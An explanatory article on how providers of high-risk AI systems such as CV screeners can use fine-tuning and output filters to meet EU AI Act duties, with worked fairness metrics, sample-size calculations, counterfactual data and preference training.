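# Fine-tuning and output filters as measures against bias and harmful outputs in high-risk AI systems

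## What the law requires and where the two measures fit

Fine-tuning and output filters are two technical measures for reducing the harm an AI system does to people. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, while an output filter checks what the model produces and can block it. In the European Union, the main legal reason to apply such measures is the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and grades AI systems by the risk their use poses. The Act bans a few uses and sets strict duties for the next grade down, high-risk systems. Most other AI systems carry light duties or none.

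Whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, not on how advanced it is. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, includes among its examples software that sorts CVs for recruiters and credit-scoring software that can deny people a loan. An assistant that helps a public agency's caseworkers decide who qualifies for a benefit is also high-risk, under the overview's heading of access to essential services. These three are stand-alone systems, and Annex III of the Act lists their uses. Other systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. These come under Annex I, and the rules for them start to apply later.

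Most of the duties fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a CV screener and a supermarket chain uses it to hire staff, the company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A chain that builds and uses its own screener is both provider and deployer.

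Many providers build on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company has trained for many tasks. A firm that turns such a model into a CV screener is still the provider of the high-risk system, but it can fine-tune the model only if it has the right kind of access. Article 25(4), as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

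### The two measures

In fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For each example, they compare the model's output with the output they want and slightly adjust its parameters, the many numbers set by earlier training, to narrow the gap. To make a CV screener treat groups more evenly, they might train it to give the same score to CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Because fine-tuning changes the model itself, it can affect every later output, including outputs on matters the examples never covered. Nobody can tell from the new parameters whether the bias has gone, so the provider has to test for it.

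An output filter is a separate rule or a second model that checks a model's outputs before they reach the user, without changing the model itself. It can block an output, rewrite it or send it to a person. A simple filter might search for anything that looks like a national identity number. A more elaborate one scores each text for how harmful it seems and stops any that score above a threshold. Suppose the benefits assistant drafts a letter to one claimant and includes another claimant's diagnosis. A filter can hold that letter back before it leaves the agency, but the model remains just as likely to make the same mistake again. Filters also let some harmful outputs through and stop some harmless ones.

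### The order of measures in Article 9(5)

Article 9 obliges the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the high-risk system is in use. Risk, in the Act, means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimates them both for normal use and for misuse that it could reasonably foresee. Once the system is on the market, data from its use may bring further risks to light. Then the provider has to choose measures, and here the law sets an order. In the official text, the European Commission's *Article 9*, it has three steps:

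1. The provider eliminates or reduces the risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development".
2. Where appropriate, the provider adds mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate.
3. The provider gives deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, trains them.

Makers of machinery follow the same order. They design out an exposed blade if they can, put a guard over it if they cannot, and only then rely on a warning label.

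Fine-tuning belongs in the first step because it changes the system's behavior before anyone uses it, while an output filter belongs in the second because it controls what the model still produces. For the benefits assistant, the provider might first fine-tune the model to stop guessing at eligibility when a file is incomplete, then add a filter that sends every draft refusal to a caseworker. Last, the provider might warn the agency that it has not tested the assistant on applications written in a second language, and train staff to check those applications by hand.

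This placement is an interpretation of the article, which mentions neither technique. The second step covers measures against risks that the provider has not been able to eliminate. This describes a filter well, since a filter is needed only because the model still produces the harm. A provider could object, with some justification, that the Act regulates the whole system and not only the model, so a filter built in from the start is also part of the "design". Authorities have not yet had to settle the point because the duty does not apply yet.

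Because the steps come in this order, a provider that knows its model is biased cannot simply add a filter. It must first show that it did what was technically feasible in the design. A provider that rents a closed model and cannot retrain it may be excused from fine-tuning, but hardly from the whole first step. It could still choose another model, remove an input that acts as a proxy for ethnic origin, or narrow the system's purpose.

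The law allows some risk to remain after the measures are applied. The provider must judge this residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. Earlier drafts required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. The final wording, with "technically feasible" and "acceptable", is less strict and leaves the provider more to justify. Article 9(4) also requires the provider to consider how the various requirements interact, so it should check how a measure against one risk affects others.

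### What Articles 10 and 15 add

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Fine-tuning also fits these parameters, so the examples a provider collects to reduce bias need the same examination for bias as the original data.

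Article 15 concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* explains. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs return as inputs. The guidance page *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring assistant that rates one demographic group too low, a bias that grows if the provider retrains the assistant on its own outputs. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions, which earlier legal work had largely overlooked.

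### The choice of technique

None of these articles requires a provider to fine-tune or filter. They require acceptable residual risk, mitigated bias and an appropriate level of accuracy, and they set some of the procedure, including the order of measures and the duty to test before release. Any techniques they mention are optional, such as the backup and fail-safe plans that Article 15 offers as one way to make a system robust. The test criteria are also largely up to the provider, because Article 9(8) requires metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose, but gives no numerical values. Two providers of CV screeners could therefore choose different metrics, thresholds and measures, and both could comply.

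The rules for the most capable general-purpose models are more concrete. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for such models on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes both techniques among its examples of safety mitigations. It lists "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" and changing the model's behaviour, "such as fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses".

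The code shows that the Commission regards both techniques as normal safety practice, but it is not evidence that a given hiring system, such as a CV screener, meets Article 9. The chapter covers only models with systemic risk, meaning risks specific to the most advanced models, and one of its recitals explicitly excludes AI systems. Its chairs drafted it on the assumption that some 5 to 15 companies would be subject to those duties. The fine-tuning in the example also has a different aim, which is to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A model can refuse all of those and still rank women's CVs below men's.

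The 2026 amendments mention similar techniques in one other place. Since 2 December 2026, they have banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material. A system that someone could readily misuse to generate such material is not banned if its provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's text gives examples of such safeguards, including refusal training, output controls and content filtering. This list does not extend to high-risk systems.

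### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendments moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendments appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

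The legislators gave two main reasons: the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard cited in the Official Journal, is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, counts one such standard published so far, on quality management. The others are still in development. Providers choosing between fine-tuning and filters today therefore have no official benchmark for either.

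If a provider lawfully placed a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the provider significantly changes its design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave bias in older systems alone, because retraining a screener to make it fairer may change the design enough to trigger the full duties. The amendments do not specify how much fine-tuning amounts to a significant change.

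### Harm in one output and harm across many

People can usually recognise a harmful output without seeing other outputs. A letter that discloses a stranger's diagnosis is harmful whatever the other letters contain, and so is an answer that insults a claimant. Some cases are harder, such as a wrong drug dose in a fluent paragraph, but an expert can still find the error from that paragraph alone.

Bias often can't be seen in any single decision. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for jobs through a CV screener, 500 from each of two groups. The screener puts forward 100 people (20%) from the first group and 60 (12%) from the second. Each of the 440 rejections in the second group may look reasonable because the applicant had too little experience, a missing certificate or a gap between jobs. At the first group's rate, another 40 people would have gone through, but nobody can say which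 40. The difference appears only when someone counts the decisions by group, and the count must cover a fair number of decisions. With 25 applicants in each group, the same rates would mean five people against three, which chance could easily produce. A gap also doesn't prove unfair treatment by itself, since the groups may differ in their qualifications. The choice of fairness metric determines how far the comparison allows for that.

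A related reason the European Commission gives for the Act is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it can be hard to judge whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in a hiring round or a benefits application. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) point out in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* that users may also not notice bias in text, and that extra training meant to limit certain content can inadvertently introduce more bias. They discuss political slant rather than hiring, but the same risk applies here, so a provider that fine-tunes a model against offensive outputs should measure bias again afterwards.

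A filter that reads one output at a time can catch a disclosed diagnosis, but it cannot detect bias in a polite and plausible rejection, even when the rejections overall are badly skewed. A provider could have software count decisions by group and raise an alarm, but by then people would already have been unfairly rejected. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour across all cases, so if it works, it is the more natural measure against biased decisions.

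To test a filter, a provider needs a sample of outputs that people have marked as harmful or harmless, whereas to test for bias it needs many decisions and some way of knowing who belongs to which group. This may mean handling data on ethnic origin or health, which EU law specially protects. Article 4a, which the amendments added, permits this under strict conditions. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and it may not pass the data on. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A provider that retrains its model a year later may therefore have to collect the data again to check whether the bias has returned.

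## Choosing the harm to reduce and measuring it

Before a provider tests a system for bias, it has to decide which groups the system might disadvantage, which metric would show this, and how large a gap to accept. If it picks the metric after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one on which the system looks fair.

### Naming the groups at risk

The provider first identifies the harm to reduce. A CV screener can keep a qualified applicant's application from the recruiter, and a fraud detector can cast suspicion on an honest claimant. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authorities looked for childcare benefits fraud with a self-learning system that used nationality as a risk factor. The system gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores, and tens of thousands of families faced wrongful accusations. The obvious test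 for such a system is to count false accusations by nationality.

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is a natural starting point for the list of groups. It prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, ethnic origin, language, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. For each ground, the provider asks how the system could infer it. Deman points out that most systems do not take protected characteristics as inputs but rely on neutral data that correlate strongly with them. In a CV, the year of graduation indicates age, and a gap between jobs often means that the applicant is a mother. Deleting the field for sex therefore does not remove the bias, and it removes information the provider needs to find that bias.

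Some harms fall on combinations of groups. A screener might treat women and older applicants fairly on average, yet reject older women at a high rate. But each further split leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the tests weaker.

### Four metrics

Suppose that a CV screener shortlists some applicants and rejects the rest, and that the provider has a reliable record of who was qualified. It can then compare two groups in four ways:

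- **Selection rate ratio.** The selection rate is the number of people shortlisted ÷ the number who applied. The ratio is one group's selection rate ÷ the rate of the most-selected group. A ratio of 1 means equal selection rates, or demographic parity.
- **Equal true positive rates.** The true positive rate is the number of qualified people shortlisted ÷ all qualified applicants. Another name for equality here is equal opportunity.
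- **Equal false positive rates.** The false positive rate is the number of unqualified people shortlisted ÷ all unqualified applicants. If both this rate and the true positive rate are equal across groups, the tool satisfies equalised odds.
- **Equal precision.** Precision is the number of qualified people shortlisted ÷ everyone shortlisted. Researchers also call equality on this metric predictive parity.

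In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 are qualified in A and 300 in B. The tool shortlists 240 qualified and 60 unqualified people from A, and 150 qualified and 50 unqualified from B. The last column of the table shows B after a correction that gives it the same true and false positive rates as A.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
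| Qualified applicants | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Unqualified applicants | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 240 | 150 | 180 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Selection rate ratio to A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 7.1% | 10% |
| Precision | 80% | 75% | 72% |

Before the correction, a qualified applicant from A has a 60% chance of being shortlisted, compared with 50% for a qualified applicant from B. Unqualified applicants from B are also less likely to be shortlisted than those from A. B therefore has a clear complaint. The tool's provider could respond by citing precision, the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified. Precision is lower for B, so if anything the tool is too generous to B. Both sides have calculated correctly, but they are measuring different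 things.

The correction equalizes the error rates. Qualified people now have the same chance of being selected whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of unqualified people. But the selection rates still differ, at 30% and 25%, and the gap in precision has grown from five percentage points to eight.

### Why the metrics conflict

The remaining gaps come from the different shares of qualified applicants, 40% in A and 30% in B. Write p for a group's share of qualified applicants, T for its true positive rate and F for its false positive rate. Then:

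selection rate = p × T + (1 − p) × F

precision = p × T ÷ (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

If T and F are the same in both groups, the gap in selection rates is the difference in p multiplied by (T − F). In the example, this is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.1), or five percentage points. The gap is zero only if both groups have the same share of qualified people or T equals F. If T equals F, the tool shortlists qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is no better than random selection.

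Rearranging the formula for precision shows the other conflict:

F = T × p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

If two groups have the same T and precision but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never shortlists an unqualified person or never shortlists a qualified one. To match A's true positive rate of 60% and precision of 80% in B, the tool would have to shortlist 180 qualified and 45 unqualified people. B's false positive rate would then be 6.4%, compared with 10% for A.

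This is the impossibility result in fairness research. When groups differ in their share of qualified people, a tool that makes both kinds of error cannot equalise true positive rates, false positive rates and precision all at once. If it equalises both error rates and is better than chance, its selection rates will differ. Fine-tuning cannot remove this conflict, because it comes from the definitions, not the model. The resulting gaps can be small, though. If 40% of A and 39% of B were qualified, and the error rates were the same as before, selection rates would differ by half a percentage point and precision by less than one. A provider could then keep every gap within a sensible tolerance.

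When the conflict is large, the provider has to choose. Napolitano (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that no choice is right in general, since it depends on what matters most and on the kind of society people want. The harm in question narrows the choice. For a CV screener with a trustworthy record of who was qualified, equal true positive rates are a strong candidate, because the main harm is passing over a qualified person. If the record reflects past discrimination, selection rates are more informative because they do not depend on the record. For a fraud detector, where a "positive" is an accusation, the false positive rate deserves the most attention.

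Hiring systems often combine parts from several companies, which complicates the choice of fairness metric. One vendor's software may extract skills from CVs and another's may rank the candidates. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that if each vendor optimises a different metric, the combined system may not meet any coherent standard of fairness. The paper recommends that vendors disclose which definition of fairness their tools aim for and that someone audit the whole system before release. Under the AI Act, the provider of the finished system is responsible for that audit.

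### Fixing the tolerance

Chance alone produces small gaps between groups, so the provider sets a tolerance rather than requiring exact equality. It might allow a difference of at most five percentage points in true positive rates. In effect, it is deciding how many additional qualified people from the worse-treated group may be rejected. With 300 qualified applicants in group B, five points is 15 people.

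The best-known tolerance is the US four-fifths rule. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The original shortlist fails this test with a ratio of 0.67, and the corrected one passes with 0.83.

The 80% rule is only a first check. An employer whose procedure fails can still defend it by showing that it is related to the job, and one whose procedure passes may still have discriminated. The ratio also depends on which outcome the provider counts. In the original shortlist, the ratio of selection rates is 0.67, but the tool rejects 70% of A and 80% of B, so the ratio of rejection rates is 0.88, which looks much better although the decisions are the same. New York City likewise requires employers to measure selection rates, and *How Supply Chain Dependencies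 Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* cautions that a tool may satisfy such an audit while other forms of discrimination persist. EU discrimination law has no equivalent of the 80% figure, so a provider that adopts it in Europe has to justify it like any other threshold.

Fixing the tolerance before the test also guards against selective use of the results. A provider that compares ten groups on four metrics makes 40 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance level, about two of them will show a "significant" gap even if the system treats everybody alike. If the provider has written down beforehand which comparisons matter, it cannot dismiss an unwelcome result as chance or present a lucky one as proof of fairness.

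### How many people a test needs

Small gaps take large samples to detect. For two groups of equal size with true rates r₁ and r₂, the standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so the test will show a gap one time in twenty when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test will detect a gap of the stated size four times in five. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. The provider needs about 290 people per group to tell a 30% selection rate from a 20% rate, and about 3,550 per group to tell 30% from 27%.

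These figures count everyone who applied. A test of true positive rates can use only qualified people, so to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 50%, the provider needs about 385 qualified people in each group. If 30% of B's applicants are qualified, the provider needs nearly 1,300 applicants from B. Even with 2,000 applicants, the gaps in false positive rate (10% against 7.1%) and precision (80% against 75%) in the shortlist example are not statistically significant at the 5% level, although the gaps in selection rate and true positive rate are.

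Bias against minorities is the hardest to test for. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a provider that wants 3,550 of its members needs about 178,000 applicants. Many employers will never have that many. A vendor that sells the same screener to hundreds of employers might, but pooling their results can hide a gap that exists at only a few of them.

### Matched-pair tests

A matched-pair test needs far fewer cases because differences between applicants, such as experience and education, cannot affect the comparison. The tester copies each CV, changes only a sign of group membership in the copy, usually the name, runs both versions through the system and records whether the outcome changes.

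Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of the CVs under names common in A and 27% under names common in B. In 4% of pairs, only the version with the A name is shortlisted, and in 1%, only the version with the B name. At the same power and significance as before, about 435 pairs are enough to detect the 3-point gap. If changing the name altered the outcome more often in both directions, the tester would need more pairs.

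A name can suggest age or social class as well as ethnic origin, so the tester should use many names for each group. Language models may also give different answers to the same question, so it helps to submit some identical copies of a CV and see how often the outcome changes.

The larger limitation is that the test measures only the effect of the sign that the tester changed. If the screener marks down career gaps, it will mark down both copies equally. The same tool could still reject far more women than men among real applicants, so the provider may see no difference in a matched-pair test even when the selection rate ratio is 0.67.

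This limit corresponds roughly to the distinction in EU law between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, and a matched-pair test creates that comparison. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. To detect it, the provider needs outcomes for real or realistic applicants, counted by group. A hiring provider that wants to cover both should run both kinds of test.

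### What draft standard prEN 18283 asks for

The European standards bodies are writing a standard on bias, prEN 18283, to support the Act's data requirements. It went out for public comment in October 2026, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists an English draft dated November. The draft covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from design choices in the algorithm.

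The draft requires providers to make the choices described above. According to Napolitano, the provider has to identify the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the Charter, then choose and justify a metric for each risk and set its error tolerances before testing. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The draft also acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise all the metrics at once.

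For the shortlist example, one entry in a bias profile might name women as the group at risk and describe the harm as qualified women not reaching a recruiter. It would then give the metric and tolerance, with reasons for using the true positive rate rather than selection rates and for tolerating a gap of five points. The test result would come last. A regulator could then dispute specific choices, for example by asking why five points is acceptable when the provider's previous model had a gap of two.

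The draft's tests also require a provider to show that its system is acceptable. This matters most for small samples. Suppose a provider tests 100 people from each group and finds selection rates of 30% for group A and 20% for group B. The difference would not be significant in an ordinary test, and the provider might conclude that there is no bias. But the data are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for B to a 22-point disadvantage. If the provider instead had to show that the gap is below, say, five points, this sample would be far from sufficient. Under the ordinary approach, a provider benefits from testing too few people, and reversing the burden of proof removes that incentive.

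The provider keeps considerable discretion. Testing is mandatory for the data and the system's outputs but only recommended for real-world outcomes, so a provider could show that its shortlists are balanced without finding out whom employers then hire. The scope on DIN's page also includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If that phrase is kept, the companies' own specification will partly determine what counts as bias, although the page ties it to the context of the AI Act.

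According to Napolitano, the draft does not require a particular metric or numerical limit, and she objects that the people affected cannot see what the provider chose. The bias profile goes to the authorities, but a rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose or which gap it considered acceptable. Her criticism is fair, but publishing the profiles would not be enough. An applicant would also need to know how the tool performed at the employer in question, which a provider's test before release cannot show.

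### Using sensitive data to detect bias

A provider can test for bias against women or older applicants under the ordinary rules on personal data, because EU law does not specially protect data on sex or age. It does specially protect data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, so testing for bias by ethnic origin or disability is harder.

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines Article 10(5) of the original Act, which allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data for bias detection and correction. The 2026 amendments deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to Article 4a, under the same conditions. These include pseudonymisation (replacing names and similar details with codes) and strictly controlling and documenting who has access. The provider must record why it needed the sensitive data and why other data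 would not do.

The main change is who may use the permission. Deployers of high-risk systems can now use it, and so can providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the processing is strictly necessary to find or correct biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Parliament and Council justified the change in a recital on the grounds that deployers can cause bias through their own actions and that systems outside the high-risk category can do similar damage, for instance by scoring applications for permits and licences. Article 4a does not require these added groups to look for bias. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to do so, and according to the recital they may use Article 4a to prepare before that duty applies.

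The employer often holds the data that the provider needs. A supermarket chain knows who applied and might ask applicants about their ethnic origin, but the ban on passing on such data seems to prevent it from sending the answers to the software company. The chain could instead count outcomes by group itself and send only the totals, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified. Some applicants may decline to answer, and those who answer may differ from the rest.

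Matched-pair tests use invented CVs, so they need nobody's sensitive data. They also make it harder to invoke Article 4a, because a provider that only wants to know whether names affect its scores can find out from invented CVs and can hardly claim to need data on real applicants' ethnic origin. The case for using that data is much stronger when the provider wants to measure true positive rates among real applicants, since invented CVs can't show how the tool treats the people who actually apply.

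### The objection that correcting bias reduces accuracy

Critics of mandatory bias correction argue that it reduces the accuracy of accurate systems. They say that if fewer people in one group are qualified, a good tool will shortlist fewer of them, and equalizing the shortlisting rates would replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

The US federal government has taken up a version of this argument. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1 July 2026) argues that consumers expect an AI system to pursue their objectives, so a company that quietly steers outputs towards other aims may be deceiving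 them, even if it does so to comply with state law. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported that this could cover companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses. A company could therefore face federal action for the kind of fine-tuning that a European provider might use to meet its duties.

The statement is a proposal, on which the FTC took comments until 31 July 2026. In announcing it, the FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that appears to coerce companies into altering outputs for ideological ends. But Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed much of that law, including its ban on algorithmic discrimination. The FTC's argument also mainly concerns tools that consumers use themselves. The customer for a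 job-screening tool is the employer, not the rejected applicant, and the employer may well have asked for a tool that treats groups evenly.

In the shortlist example, the objection that reducing bias lowers accuracy holds for some corrections but not others. Before the correction, the tool decides correctly on 800 of B's 1,000 applicants: it shortlists 150 qualified people and rejects 650 unqualified ones. Once its error rates match those for A, it decides correctly on 810. Suppose the provider then also raises B's selection rate to 30%, and the 50 extra people shortlisted include 20 who are qualified and 30 who are not. Correct decisions fall back to 800, and precision drops from 72% to 67%. The provider should weigh this loss of accuracy and record it.

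Even this calculation depends on an accurate record of who was qualified. That record often comes from recruiters' past decisions, and a group that faced discrimination will appear less often among past hires. If recruiters wrongly marked 50 qualified people in group B as unqualified, a tool that rejects all 50 will have those rejections counted as correct, so repeating the recruiters' mistakes raises its measured accuracy.

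Civil rights groups made a similar point in comments to the FTC. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), signed with eight other organisations, argues that bias itself causes inaccurate outputs. Its example is a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and denies Black applicants in similar situations. The committee contends that, under the FTC's theory, a company that tried to fix this would be deceiving its customers. It also disputes that such systems predict human behaviour accurately. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejects the idea that addressing bias necessarily makes a system less accurate.

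Discrimination law can also protect people from being judged by their group's average, even when the statistics are sound. Someone in a group with a higher average risk may personally be a low risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use accurate actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums. Meta defended its system in France on related grounds, arguing that Facebook's algorithm simply shows job advertisements to the people most interested in them, but the French equalities regulator found the system discriminatory in October 2025.

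Accuracy still matters in cases of indirect discrimination. An employer can defend a neutral criterion that disadvantages a group if the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Evidence that the criterion predicts job performance helps to show this. The defence is weaker if another model predicts almost as well with a smaller gap between groups, so a provider should keep the results for the alternatives it tried.

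The law also limits how a provider may close a gap. The quickest way to equalise rates is to set a lower cut-off score for group B. But then two applicants with the same score can get different results because of their group, which can be direct discrimination. Retraining the model to assess qualifications equally well in both groups carries less of that risk.

A provider that sells in both markets can reduce the conflict by disclosing its choice. The FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. The provider could state the fairness metric, the tolerance and the measured effect on accuracy in its instructions for use, alongside the accuracy metrics.

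## How a model is fine-tuned to reduce bias

Once a provider has chosen its metric and tolerance, its developers assemble examples, choose a training objective, train the model, and compare it with the original on data they kept out of training. The objective is a formula, usually called the loss, that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Each update to the parameters lowers the loss slightly on a small batch of examples.

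To compare the two models, the developers run both on the same test. If they copy a CV under ten names, they must put all ten copies in the training data or all ten in the test data. Otherwise, the test will contain CVs that the model was trained on. The test should also use names that never appeared in training, because a model can learn to ignore 40 particular names and still react to others.

*Bias mitigation*, a guidance page that maps engineering practice to the AI Act, groups techniques by whether they act before, during or after training. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), an international technical specification, also separates data techniques from training techniques and includes a passage on pre-trained models. The European standards bodies provisionally adopted the specification in 2024, but it is not a harmonised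 standard.

### Balanced and counterfactual examples

The simplest method leaves the objective alone and changes the data. One version gives some examples more weight than others. Suppose a provider trains on 2,000 past decisions, half from each of two groups, in which recruiters shortlisted 30% of group A and 20% of group B. The weight for each example is:

weight = share of the group × share of the outcome ÷ share of examples with both

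A shortlisted applicant from group B gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.25 ÷ 0.10 = 1.25, and one from group A gets 0.83. With these weights, both groups have a selection rate of 25% in the training data. Calculating the weights takes very little computation, but the provider must know every applicant's group. The method also aims at equal selection rates even if the provider chose another metric.

The other version adds counterfactual examples. The developers copy each record, change only the sign of group membership, and keep the same target. Here are two such records for a CV scorer, both invented:

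| | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Thomas Keller | Mehmet Yıldız |
| Post | Warehouse supervisor | Warehouse supervisor |
| Experience | Six years in logistics, two as team leader | Six years in logistics, two as team leader |
| Certificates | Forklift licence, first aid | Forklift licence, first aid |
| Target score | 72 | 72 |
| Model's score before the update | 74 | 66 |

If the loss is the squared error, it is 4 for the first record and 36 for the second. Its slope is 4 for the first score and −12 for the second, so one update pushes Keller's score down a little and Yıldız's score up three times as strongly. The developers could reduce the loss somewhat by making the model value forklift licences more. That would raise both scores together and could bring the average from 70 to 72, but it would leave the eight-point gap. To close the gap, the update has to change how the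 name affects the score. A single update moves the scores by a fraction of a point, and the name loses its influence only over thousands of pairs with many different names.

The targets may be biased. Suppose a recruiter had given a real Mehmet Yıldız 64 for the same CV that earned Thomas Keller 72. After each CV is copied under the other name with its score unchanged, each name appears once with 64 and once with 72, so the name no longer predicts the score. But if Yıldız's CV also lists Turkish as a language, the copy under Keller's name lists it too, and Turkish still predicts the lower score.

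Names for the training copies need to be chosen as carefully as those in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which tests CV screening with 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. The names come from lists that earlier researchers had validated against voter and mortgage records. Changing gender can also mean rewriting the job titles and descriptions. According to *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), French, Spanish and German profiles need extensive rewriting because their grammar marks gender throughout, while English ones often need few changes. A language model can make the swaps, but someone still has to check that the qualifications are unchanged. The prompt in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) tells the model to pick the most natural replacement from a list, so that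 "young researcher" becomes "senior researcher" rather than "oldmen researcher".

### Preference training

A model that writes assessments has no single correct output to copy, so developers often train it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a CV with a woman's name and a two-year gap, the preferred answer might discuss her qualifications and suggest asking about the gap. The rejected answer might guess that she has small children and will want short hours.

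Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs directly, without first building a separate model to score answers. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₁|x) ÷ π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) ÷ π₀(y₂|x))])

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developers average the loss over all pairs.

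The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the even-handed answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which matters because the developers want to change how it treats groups and little else.

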